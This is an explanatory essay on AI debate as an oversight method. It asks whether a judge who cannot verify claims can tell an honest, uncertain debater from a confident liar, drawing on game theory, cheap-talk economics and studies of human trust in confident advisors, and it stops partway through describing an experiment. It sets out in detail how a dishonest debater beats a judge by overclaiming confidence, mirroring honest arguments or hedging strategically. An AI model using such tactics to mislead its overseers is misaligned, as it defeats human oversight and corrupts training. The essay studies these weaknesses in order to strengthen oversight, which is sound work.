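# Confident falsehood against honest uncertainty in AI debate when the judge cannot check claims

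## What is the problem with a judge who can check neither debater?

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions honestly when the people training them could not work out the answers themselves. Two systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers still pursue it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, uses it to sketch an argument that an AI research agent inside a company would not sabotage the company's research. The argument rests on four claims, one of which is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. That claim is harder to defend when the judge cannot check what either debater says.

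Debate is meant to address a weakness in the usual way of training models. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers and then train it to produce the kind they prefer, which works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that evaluators often favour flattering or persuasive answers over truthful ones, which rewards a model for pleasing them at the expense of accuracy. A second system rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes might correct for this, since people often recognise an error once someone points it out.

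### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner, following an instruction such as to prefer the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning. Both debaters can be copies of a single system that improves by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the system's opening answer. Nobody supplies the correct answer at any point, and the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so the debaters learn to say whatever persuades the judge.

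Irving and his co-authors hoped the truth would win debates. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in the debate game. They added that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they expected training to lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a debater who switched to lying would lose.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead at first. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater gives up on changing the judge's mind. The judge then decides from this one line of argument, chosen by two opponents who each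 want to win, without seeing every consideration for and against each place.

As a second, more exact example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, at least one half-total is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over one number, and the judge can catch the lie with some addition and a test of whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

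Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A judge limited to quick computation, watching two perfect debaters, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one debater, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify, which computer scientists believe to be a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach that limit. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) still describes powerful agents that reduce a hard question to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

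### Where the checking happens

The counting example depends entirely on its last step. Alice's totals are not evidence by themselves, but each one commits her to a smaller claim, and the judge can test the smallest one.

Formal models of debate assume that the judge can check something. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) represents the world as a list of features, which the debaters reveal one at a time. The judge can verify any one feature per debate. The paper leaves lies about features out of its analysis because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and penalise it, so a debater would never gain by lying. The single test therefore works mostly as a deterrent.

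The original experiments also guaranteed the judge some true information. In one, the debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in turn by an honest and a dishonest debater. In a game for people, Alice and Bob could see a photograph and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal one true pixel to a judge who could not see the photograph. If Alice lied about the colour of a point, Bob could expose her by revealing that pixel, so not revealing it amounted to agreeing with her. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win in informal games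 among staff. These results are evidence for debate when some truth is guaranteed, but they leave open what happens without that guarantee. Irving and his co-authors said plainly that, in the extreme case, debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Even when a debate could reach a claim the judge can check, debaters do not always move toward it. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran between people in 2019, mostly on physics puzzles such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. In free-form argument, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and drew attention away from weak points. The team therefore required each debater to support its position with a few short claims. The opponent objects, one disputed objection becomes the subject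 of the next round, and the verdict on the final round decides the whole debate. They also let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which they call cross-examination. These rules bring the judge to one narrow claim, which helps only if the judge can tell whether that claim is true.

If the judge can check neither debater, the dispute still narrows, but it ends with one debater saying heads and the other saying tails. Lying and contradicting the lie each take one sentence, and the judge can test neither, so honesty loses the advantage it was supposed to have. The judge can rely only on any opinion it already held and on the debaters' manner, including how sure each one sounds.

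### Three ways a claim can escape the judge

An uncheckable claim is true or false, but the judge cannot test it against any available evidence. Claims are uncheckable for different reasons, and the reason affects what a debate can still accomplish.

**The evidence exists but the judge cannot see it.** Suppose two debaters have read a contract, and a judge who has not must decide whether it allows early termination. Many debate experiments have this form, with the debaters reading a story and the judge seeing only what they say about it. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for instance, the judge sees only the debate transcript. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters can also show the judge short excerpts from the story. If the judge can trust that the excerpts are genuine, much of the dispute becomes checkable. This favours honesty,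 because one excerpt can refute a false claim that nothing in the contract forbids early termination, though no short excerpt can prove such a claim. Without trustworthy excerpts, the judge must rely on what the debaters say the document contains.

**The evidence is lost, or nobody ever recorded it.** For example, a debate might be about whether a caretaker locked a storeroom on a particular evening some years ago. There was no camera or log, and the caretaker does not remember. The question has a true answer, but no debater can quote anything that would settle it, and better rules about quotation would not help. The debaters usually don't know the answer either. They may know something relevant, such as the caretaker's habits, but an honest debater will rarely be certain.

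**The judge sees the evidence but cannot understand it.** Two debaters show a layman an X-ray and disagree over whether a faint line is a fracture. Looking harder will not help him decide. Debate can sometimes get around this problem. Irving and his co-authors imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied, which the debaters reduce to one inference. If Alice grants that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, she cannot deny that the object is unique. A reader who doesn't know what a left adjoint is can still see that this follows. But Irving and his co-authors concede that people routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalise in this way, and the faint line on the X-ray seems to be such a case.

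Experiments suggest that debate helps a judge who lacks information more than one who lacks skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate can beat consultancy (a single AI arguing its case to the judge without an opponent) when the judge lacks a passage that the debaters can reveal. The gains are smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where a weak judge faces a stronger system. Results from hidden-passage debates are therefore a poor guide to what a judge will do when there is no passage to reveal.

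### Seventy per cent against ninety-nine

The 2018 proposal allows for uncertainty. Judges would reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater also shows that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise debaters could escape every question by claiming that nobody can know. For example, suppose the debaters are discussing a long game and have only 100 moves in which to do it. Alice says that the outcome lies too deep to resolve, and proves it by playing on for 100 moves without Bob being able to force a result. For arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence, the proposal suggests that the rules could require debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. It warns that such debates would need testing, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Both provisions assume that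 someone can demonstrate something to the judge, either that the question really is too deep or that the stated confidence is too high.

That assumption doesn't hold in the storeroom question. The true answer is that the caretaker locked the door. The honest debater argues for this answer but has only the caretaker's habits to go on, so it tells the judge that the answer is 70% likely. The dishonest debater argues that the door was open and claims to be 99% sure. Suppose it knows exactly what its opponent knows, so its honest estimate for an open door would be 30%. The judge has no relevant evidence to consult, and nobody will ever find out what happened. One debater has put the probability that the caretaker locked the door at 70%, and the other has in effect put it at 1%. Which debater should win, and how sure should the judge be?

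Four terms are useful here. Each concerns stated confidence, which is the certainty a speaker expresses in words or as a number, regardless of what the speaker privately believes.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a speaker is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true. So an honest, well-calibrated debater who says 70% will argue for the wrong answer about three times in ten, though it is right in the storeroom example. To assess a debater's calibration, the judge would have to learn whether each of a long run of its claims was true, which never happens when the judge cannot check the answers.

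Hedging means expressing less than full certainty. The honest debater rightly hedges, but a speaker can also express more doubt than it has in order to avoid blame.

Overclaiming means stating more confidence than one has. The dishonest debater overclaims by 69 percentage points. A debater can also overclaim for a true answer. If the honest debater had announced 99% for the locked door, it would have overclaimed, and a judge who believed it would have reached the right answer for a bad reason. Someone who sincerely feels 99% sure and is usually wrong is badly calibrated but does not overclaim.

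The confidence heuristic is the rule of believing whichever speaker sounds surer. In the storeroom example, it leads the judge to the false answer. It might still be sensible in ordinary life, where people who sound sure often have good reason to be. Whether a rational judge should give it any weight here is a separate question.

In the case as set up, the evidence is thin. The honest debater says 70% because that is all the facts support, and it has nothing further to disclose. A different debater might be nearly certain and still unable to show why. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, think experts are justified in 90% confidence far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layman could verify step by step. The expert may be relying on experience and trained intuition, roughly as the radiologist does with the faint line. The 2019 team met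 a similar problem with a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, the coiled-spring toy. Videos showed beyond doubt what the toy does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions because they did not expect debate to work on them.

A dishonest debater can also easily imitate an honest one who is certain of something but cannot demonstrate it. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that has prime factors nobody has been able to find. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to argue that the number has such factors. The dishonest debater denies it, claiming that there is no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without knowing where the factors lie. The dishonest debater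 likewise insists that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but cannot say where. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge might learn that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they report that they could build arguments with the same structure for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these looked much like honest ones.

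A judge who hears "I am 98% sure, but I cannot show you" may be listening to an expert or to a liar. If the judge discounts all confidence that comes without a demonstration, it penalizes the expert along with the liar, which gives the expert a motive to understate its certainty. If the judge takes such confidence at face value, a debater who is honestly 70% sure loses to one who claims to be 99% sure.

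## Should a rational judge give any weight to stated confidence?

In probability theory, how far a speaker's confidence should move a judge depends on how often speakers with true claims sound that confident, compared with speakers whose claims are false. Discounting all unexplained confidence and taking it at face value both wrongly give it a fixed worth.

### When sounding sure is evidence

Suppose speakers sound sure 80% of the time when their claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, and the judge starts out thinking each claim is as likely to be true as false. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 80 true claims and 40 false ones will sound sure, so a sure-sounding claim is true 80 times in 120, or 67%. The ratio of the 80% rate to the 40% rate, here 2, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the judge's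 starting odds by this ratio. Hesitation is evidence too, since 20 true claims and 60 false ones will sound hesitant, so a hesitant claim is true only 25% of the time.

Suppose that only one of two debaters, Alice and Bob, is right, and that the judge starts at 50% for each. Suppose also that each debater's manner depends only on whether its own claim is true, and that a debater sounds sure 80% of the time when right and 40% of the time when wrong. If Alice sounds sure and Bob hesitates, this pattern has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 if Alice is right and 0.4 × 0.2 if Bob is right. The odds are therefore six to one for Alice, or 86%. If both sound sure, the two observations cancel and the judge stays at 50%.

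The confidence heuristic is therefore a reasonable rule among speakers like these, but it can fail if the rates change. If speakers with false claims learn to sound sure 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 and sounding sure is no evidence either way. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, a study of how buyers and investors respond to information, calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every prior belief unchanged. If the same speakers sound sure 95% of the time, sounding sure counts slightly against a claim and lowers the probability that it is true to 46%.

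To use the ratio, the judge needs to know both rates. People often learn them by finding out later whether, for example, a mechanic was right. A judge that never finds out which claims were true cannot measure the rates from its own debates. It could use rates measured in debates on questions with known answers, but a debater that can tell the two kinds of question apart has no reason to behave the same way on both.

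### The storeroom case in numbers

In the storeroom case, the honest debater puts the probability that the caretaker locked the door at 70%, and the dishonest debater in effect puts it at 1%. A judge that takes both numbers at face value and treats the speakers as equally reliable has to combine the two numbers somehow.

One common method averages the log-odds, which means taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 70% are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and odds of 1% are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. Their product is 0.0236, and its square root is 0.154, which corresponds to a probability of about 13%. A plain average of 70% and 1% gives about 36%. A judge that mistook the two numbers for independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds without taking the root and get about 2%. All three methods put the true answer below 50%, so the honest debater loses. For other pairs of claims, the table gives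 the judge's resulting belief that the door was locked.

| Honest debater's confidence in "locked" | Dishonest debater's confidence in "open" | Belief after averaging log-odds | Belief after a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 13% | 36% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 5% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 23% | 46% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Under either method, a debater always does better by claiming more confidence, and the one who states the higher number wins. The plain average limits the damage from extreme numbers, since the liar gains less than half a percentage point by going from 99% to 99.9%. Averaging log-odds rewards that step heavily.

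The honest debater can bring the judge back to 50% only by claiming 99% as well, which misstates its confidence. With both debaters at 99%, the judge ends at 50% whether the caretaker's habits supported a locked door at 51%, 70% or 95%. A judge that rewards confidence therefore gives the honest debater a reason to withhold its 70% estimate, the only useful number in the debate.

The face-value judge also does worse than a judge that tosses a coin. Suppose that on many questions like this one, the honest debater is 70% sure and well calibrated, and the opposing liar claims to be 99% sure. The honest debater is right on 70% of these questions. The face-value judge always sides with the liar, who claims more confidence, so it is right on 30%, while the coin-tossing judge is right on half.

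If liars always say 99% and honest debaters rarely do, a cleverer judge might infer that a debater who says 70% is honest, side with it, and treat its answer as 70% likely to be right. This works only until liars learn to state lower confidence.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists study the liar's position under the name of cheap talk, meaning messages that affect the speaker only through what the listener does about them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the founding model, in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in.

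Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the logic with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that does not. The firm wants able people in a demanding job and less able people in an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she wants what the firm wants, so she says truthfully how able she is. The firm can believe her, even though a less able applicant could make the same claim just as easily. If instead the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

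An applicant who wants to seem only somewhat better than she is falls between these cases. If the firm subtracted a fixed amount from her claim, she would add the same amount to it. She can still credibly make vague claims. In a textbook example that Wolitzky (2024) gives MIT economics students in *Lecture 4*, the truth lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high. With a single message, the speaker can credibly convey only whether the truth is below or above 0.3, because finer claims would tempt it to exaggerate. The more the speaker wants to inflate the estimate, the less it can convey, and once this bias reaches 0.25, a single message conveys nothing.

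A debater, like the Sally who wants the better-paid job in any case, wants the judge to believe its side whatever the truth, so its bias is as large as possible. Wolitzky lists this case, where the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, among those in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

More talk does not help a speaker with such a bias. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model in which one generation sends messages to the next about whether to cooperate. Every type of sender, well-meaning or not, wants more cooperation from the receiver. If one conversation led to more cooperation than another, every type would steer toward it, so the receiver could learn nothing from which conversation took place. The same reasoning covers any finite number of rounds. But Wolitzky shows that when interests partly overlap, two rounds can sometimes convey more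 than one.

When the judge cannot check claims, adding an opponent does not make up for a lone speaker's weak incentives to be honest, though advocates of debate hope it will. Suppose the dishonest debater always says what an honest debater would have said had the evidence pointed the other way. The honest debater says with 70% confidence that the door was locked, and cites the caretaker's careful habits. The dishonest one says with 70% confidence that it was open, and cites careless habits. Had the evidence favoured an open door, the two would have swapped roles and the judge would have heard the same words. The judge therefore gives the same verdict in both cases and is right in only one. If it began with even odds, it is right half the time, however it weighs confidence, so a dishonest debater can always win at least half its debates.

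The argument holds only if the liar can say anything an honest debater could say. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for AI debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Their judge starts from what it already knows and adds each message's log-likelihood ratio to its log-odds. In the worst equilibrium, it errs exactly as often as it would if it ignored the debate. It need not do worse, since it can always ignore the debate, but it isn't guaranteed to do better, because in at least one equilibrium the messages are unrelated to the truth.

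Chen and colleagues stress that this is a worst case, and they cite experiments by other groups in which competitive debate helped the judge. Those results are consistent with the mirror argument if something kept the liars from matching the honest side, such as true passages they could not forge or a limit to their skill. Chen and colleagues also warn that real judges, unlike the one in their proof, can judge worse after hearing a debate than they would have without it.

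In theory, a receiver can sometimes make opposed experts honest by threatening both. Wolitzky describes a receiver that responds to conflicting reports with an action both experts dislike, so neither gains by contradicting a truthful rival. He doubts that such equilibria are robust. A debate judge can't make this threat anyway, because the game is zero-sum, so no verdict hurts both debaters.

A more promising exception still fits debate poorly. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and only wants to make a sale. The buyer can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one, and both end up better off. A debater might similarly be candid about which of its arguments is stronger. But the buyer can choose either good or neither, while the judge in a debate has only two verdicts, and the debater cares a great deal which one the judge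 picks. Even the seller's honesty is fragile, since it depends on the seller not caring which message it sends. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that when there are two possible facts, some equilibria of this kind vanish if the speaker's preferences depend even slightly on the truth.

### Statements that cannot be false

Economists get a different answer when speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has a fixed number of facts about a product. He may report or withhold each one but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows how many facts there are and assumes that any missing fact is unfavorable. In equilibrium, the salesman conceals nothing that matters.

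The proof relies on a rational buyer's estimates being correct on average, so that overestimating some products would mean underestimating others. The salesman can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate of the product is never lower than the full facts would justify. Since the estimates are never too low, they are never too high either. The result weakens if the buyer can take in only a few facts. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones, though the buyer still assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported.

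Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when rivalry between speakers helps a decision-maker. A sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the speakers' motives may not need rivalry. For a naive or poorly informed one, rivalry is not generally enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full revelation as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known. Debate meets this condition because one of the two debaters always gains from the truth. This is a good theoretical case for debate, but it depends on the debaters' statements being provable.

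The contrast also explains the flaw in the confidence heuristic. A judge who thinks "If you were sure, you would have said so" is reasoning like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who can treat silence as bad news because a salesman could have proved any good news he had. But a debater with a weak case can say "99%" as easily as one with a strong case, so the judge has no such reason to treat 70% as an admission of weakness.

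### Distrusting the surer speaker

A judge that sides with whoever claims less confidence can also be exploited, because a liar can understate its confidence. In the storeroom case, the honest debater's 70% beats the liar's 99% at first, but the liar can switch to 65%. The honest debater then loses if it keeps stating its real confidence. If it lowers its number to compete, both sides move toward 50% and their numbers again have nothing to do with the evidence. The rule is even harsher on a debater with a strong case, since an honest 95% loses to a liar who says 60%.

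Once liars have learned to hedge, the likelihood ratio reverses and favours confident speakers. If truthful speakers then sound sure 60% of the time and liars 20%, the ratio is 3, and a judge that still distrusts confidence is ignoring good evidence or using it backwards. If the judge starts trusting confidence, the liars start sounding sure again, so neither side can settle until the ratio is 1.

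A milder policy is to cap stated confidence, for example by treating any claim above 80% as 80%. If an honest debater gives the true answer 70% and a liar gives the false one 99%, averaging the log-odds leaves the judge with 43% on the true answer, compared with 13% without the cap. The honest debater still loses if the judge must name a winner, but the judge's belief is far less wrong, and a debater who is 70% sure can gain at most 10 points of counted confidence by overclaiming. The drawback is that an expert who is rightly 98% sure is also counted as 80% sure. Lowering the cap reduces the incentive to overclaim but also gives the judge less information. With a cap of 50%, the judge ignores the numbers entirely, which is the best policy under the cheap-talk analysis when a liar can imitate anything. A higher cap may work better against less skilled liars, but the judge would have to know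 how skilled they are.

### What could put the information back

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and provable disclosure as the extremes of a continuum. Between them are speakers who can lie but face a penalty for doing so. Whether a judge can learn anything from stated confidence depends on whether overclaiming hurts the dishonest debater more than honest confidence hurts its opponent.

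The obvious deterrent is a penalty when the claim turns out to be false. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies a setting very close to a debate. Two equally informed senders with opposed interests report to a decision-maker choosing between two alternatives, and each sender's penalty grows the further its report strays from the truth. When the penalty is prohibitive, the decision-maker can rely on the reports and always choose correctly. But a penalty that depends on the truth coming out deters lying only if that is likely enough. If a win is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that the truth later comes out, the fine must exceed 20 to make the lie not worthwhile, and if the chance is zero, no fine is large enough. In the storeroom case nobody will ever learn whether the door was locked, so a penalty fails unless the debater believes that someone might find out, or faces audits on other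 questions.

Some speakers are reluctant to lie even when they won't be caught. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and they read one bargaining experiment as a sign that some people tell the truth despite an incentive not to. Among people, this reluctance keeps the likelihood ratio above 1 even where nobody can check. A reward that depends only on the verdict does not create this reluctance in a debater.

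Another possibility is to ask for details that only the truthful side can supply. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, models debates in which the true state of the world limits the arguments each side can make. He imagines a politician who hears two economists and checks the eight historical examples they submit between them. The economist with the better case has more examples to choose from, and a well-designed game lets the politician estimate roughly how many each one had. This would defeat the mirror strategy, because the liar could no longer match its opponent, but it works only because the politician checks the examples. A judge that cannot check them will get as many plausible examples as it asks for from either side, since a fluent system can invent a detail, such as the caretaker always returning the key to the porter at six, as easily as an honest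 one can recall it.

Contradictions are more useful to a judge who cannot check claims, because the judge can see that two statements conflict without being able to test either. For example, a debater might be 99% sure that the door was open and later put the chance that someone locked it at 40%. The value of this evidence again depends on how often honest debaters and liars contradict themselves. Suppose honest debaters do so in 5% of debates, through carelessness, and liars in 20%. Hearing a contradiction then lowers the judge's belief in a claim from 50% to 20%. Hearing none raises it only to 54%, because most liars also avoid contradicting themselves. The storeroom liar makes only one claim with one number attached, so it cannot contradict itself until an opponent makes it say more.

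## Do people believe the surer speaker when they cannot check?

Human judges bring habits to a debate from ordinary conversation, where sounding sure is often good evidence of being right. Since about 2000, psychologists have tested these habits, often by giving people advice and varying how confident the advisor sounds but not how often the advisor is right.

### A rule for people who want the same thing

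Thomas and McFadyen named and proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a theory, without running an experiment. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace it to two assumptions: speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of what they know, and listeners are persuaded in proportion to the confidence they hear. For example, two friends are choosing between restaurants, and one has a sister who has eaten at both. The friend with the sister sounds surer and the other gives way, so both get a better meal, even if the sister is never mentioned. Thomas and McFadyen proved that when two people share a goal but know different things, this rule reliably leads them to the best joint choice.

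The proof does not cover people whose interests conflict. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose confident promises are unlikely to persuade a customer. A debater has a similar conflict of interest with the judge, but the judge may still follow the heuristic out of habit.

### Two advisors who were right equally often

In three experiments, Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One advisor was fairly well calibrated. The other always favored the same outcome but gave more extreme probabilities, for instance 80% where the first said 65%. Both were right about the same 18 stocks. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study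 finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

The students also wrongly thought the overconfident advisor knew more. In the third experiment, the advisors' confidence affected how many correct calls the students believed each had made, although the totals were equal. An exaggeration of 15 percentage points was enough to distort their view of the advisors' records, even though the students had seen how the stocks turned out.

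The preference has another possible explanation. A student might compare the two advisors one stock at a time and ask whose number was nearer to what happened. The overconfident advisor wins on the 18 stocks both got right and loses on the 6 both got wrong, so a student could prefer that advisor without believing that confidence is a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone noted that students may have preferred the extreme judgments because they were easier to tell apart. The students also had no money at stake. Most importantly for debate, students chose which advisor they would hire, but the two advisors never disagreed about a stock, so the experiment did not test whose answer people would believe.

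### The same advisors, with and without the answers

The experiments most relevant to an uncheckable debate varied whether people could find out that an advisor was wrong. People tend to prefer confident advisors, but in studies of eyewitness testimony, an exposed error did more damage to a confident witness than to a hesitant one. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference depended on how easily people could compare a speaker's confidence with the facts.

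In their Study 1, 184 people, over 90% of them students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each stranger, participants divided 100% probability among 14 ten-pound ranges between 90 and 230 pounds. They then saw advice that named one range and gave the advisor's confidence in it, and they could revise their guesses. The experimenters truthfully told participants that the strangers' weights fell within the 90-to-230-pound limits, and also said that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph. Accurate guesses earned tickets for a $100 prize.

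Each participant received advice from one of four fictional advisors, who were either confident or hesitant and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisors stated confidence levels between 85% and 100%, averaging 95%, and hesitant ones between 25% and 35%, averaging 30%. On the first five photographs, accurate advisors always named the right weight range, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four ranges, or roughly 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the person's real weight after each of these photographs. On the last five, all the advice was correct, and participants saw neither a confidence figure nor the real weight.

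Sah and colleagues had participants rate the advisor's credibility at the end, on questions such as whether the advisor was competent and reliable. They also calculated how far each participant moved toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the participant's first guess and the advisor's. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant adopted it fully.

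When participants could see the answers, they rated confident advisors slightly more credible than hesitant ones if the advice was accurate (4.00 against 3.67) and much less credible if it was inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). How far they moved toward the advice depended almost entirely on its accuracy (0.84 for accurate advice and 0.54 for inaccurate advice), and confidence made no reliable difference.

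This was an easy test of overconfidence. If an advisor's 95% confidence were well calibrated, five misses in a row would happen about once in three million tries, so people could notice something was wrong without a feel for probability. An advisor who claims 80% and is right 65% of the time would be much harder to catch, which may partly explain why Price and Stone's students did not mark down their overconfident advisor.

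Study 2 repeated the task with 377 people, again mostly students, and five photographs. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the advisor had been, and a second group never did. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor | Movement toward a confident advisor | Movement toward a hesitant advisor | Reliable difference? |
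|---|---|---|---|
| Free (Study 1) | 0.67 | 0.71 | No |
| Free (Study 2) | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| For sale (Study 2) | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |
| None (Study 2) | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |

Without feedback, participants adopted a confident advisor's view almost completely. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds and then heard 180 would typically have ended near 178 with a confident advisor and near 168 with a hesitant one. Accuracy had no effect, as one would expect when participants had almost nothing to judge it by. They moved 77% of the way toward accurate advisors and 79% of the way toward advisors who were wrong every time. Participants also rated confident advisors as more credible than hesitant ones, at 3.54 against 3.20. Based on the test statistics that Sah and colleagues report, the gaps in influence and credibility were each about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the usual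 conventions in psychology.

Participants without feedback rated a confident, accurate advisor fairly cautiously, at 3.54, while participants who had seen the same advisor proved right rated it 4.41. Yet both groups moved about equally far toward its advice (0.89 and 0.84). A judge may therefore sincerely say that confidence alone doesn't impress it and still follow the confident speaker.

This contrast is the central human finding for debates that the judge cannot check, because the advice was identical across the conditions and only the feedback changed. Confidence backfired when feedback was free but helped the advisor when nobody could catch the error. A judge who never learns the answers is always in the position of the no-feedback group, so the storeroom liar who claims 99% does not face the risk that the confident, inaccurate advisor faced in Study 1. Gruning and Krueger call settings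 with noisy, late or hard-to-get feedback "wicked" environments and argue that confidence does not indicate accuracy there, yet Sah's participants relied on confidence most in those settings.

Sah and colleagues analysed each feedback condition separately, so their evidence that confidence has more influence as feedback disappears is less direct than their evidence within each condition. Participants also heard only one advisor, with no rival to contradict it. They knew the advisor had seen a better photograph, and they had no reason to think it wanted to mislead them. When advisors are honest and better informed, following the surer one is sensible. The participants went wrong only because the experimenters had removed the usual link between confidence and accuracy.

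The gap in confidence was also larger between the advisors, at 65 points, than between the storeroom debaters, whose 70% and 99% are 29 points apart. The scales differ too, because 30% confidence in one range out of 14 is well above the roughly 7% of a blind guess, while in a two-sided debate anything below 50% favors the other side.

### Which advisor people bother to check

The group that could buy feedback resembles a judge that can check some claims but not all. Only 44% of these participants ever bought feedback. On average, the group bought it 0.63 times out of five when the advisor was confident and 1.58 times when the advisor was hesitant. The advisor's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it.

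Participants who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way toward confident advisors and 0.42 of the way toward hesitant ones. Among those who did buy it, confidence had no effect (0.67 and 0.68). Sah and colleagues warn that buying feedback may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to buy it. People already suspicious of confident talk may have been more willing to pay.

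In some models of debate, the judge can verify one claim, and the threat of that check keeps debaters honest. If judges choose what to check as these participants did, they will tend to check the debater who admitted some doubt. That might help the honest debater by confirming its claim, but the debater claiming 99% confidence would be less likely to be checked than those models assume.

### Partners who gain by agreeing

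Pulford and colleagues ran what they describe as the first tests of the whole chain in Thomas and McFadyen's theory, from knowledge to confidence to persuasion. In all three experiments, participants worked in pairs, and both members earned more if they chose the same answer and most if that answer was right. On each critical trial, one member had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and neither could see the other's.

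In Experiment 1, 56 undergraduates role-played identifying a criminal in pairs. Each had a computer-made likeness of the suspect and the same nine photographs. A strong likeness closely resembled one of the faces, and a weak one did not closely resemble any of them. The pair talked for up to two minutes, and then each wrote down a choice. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

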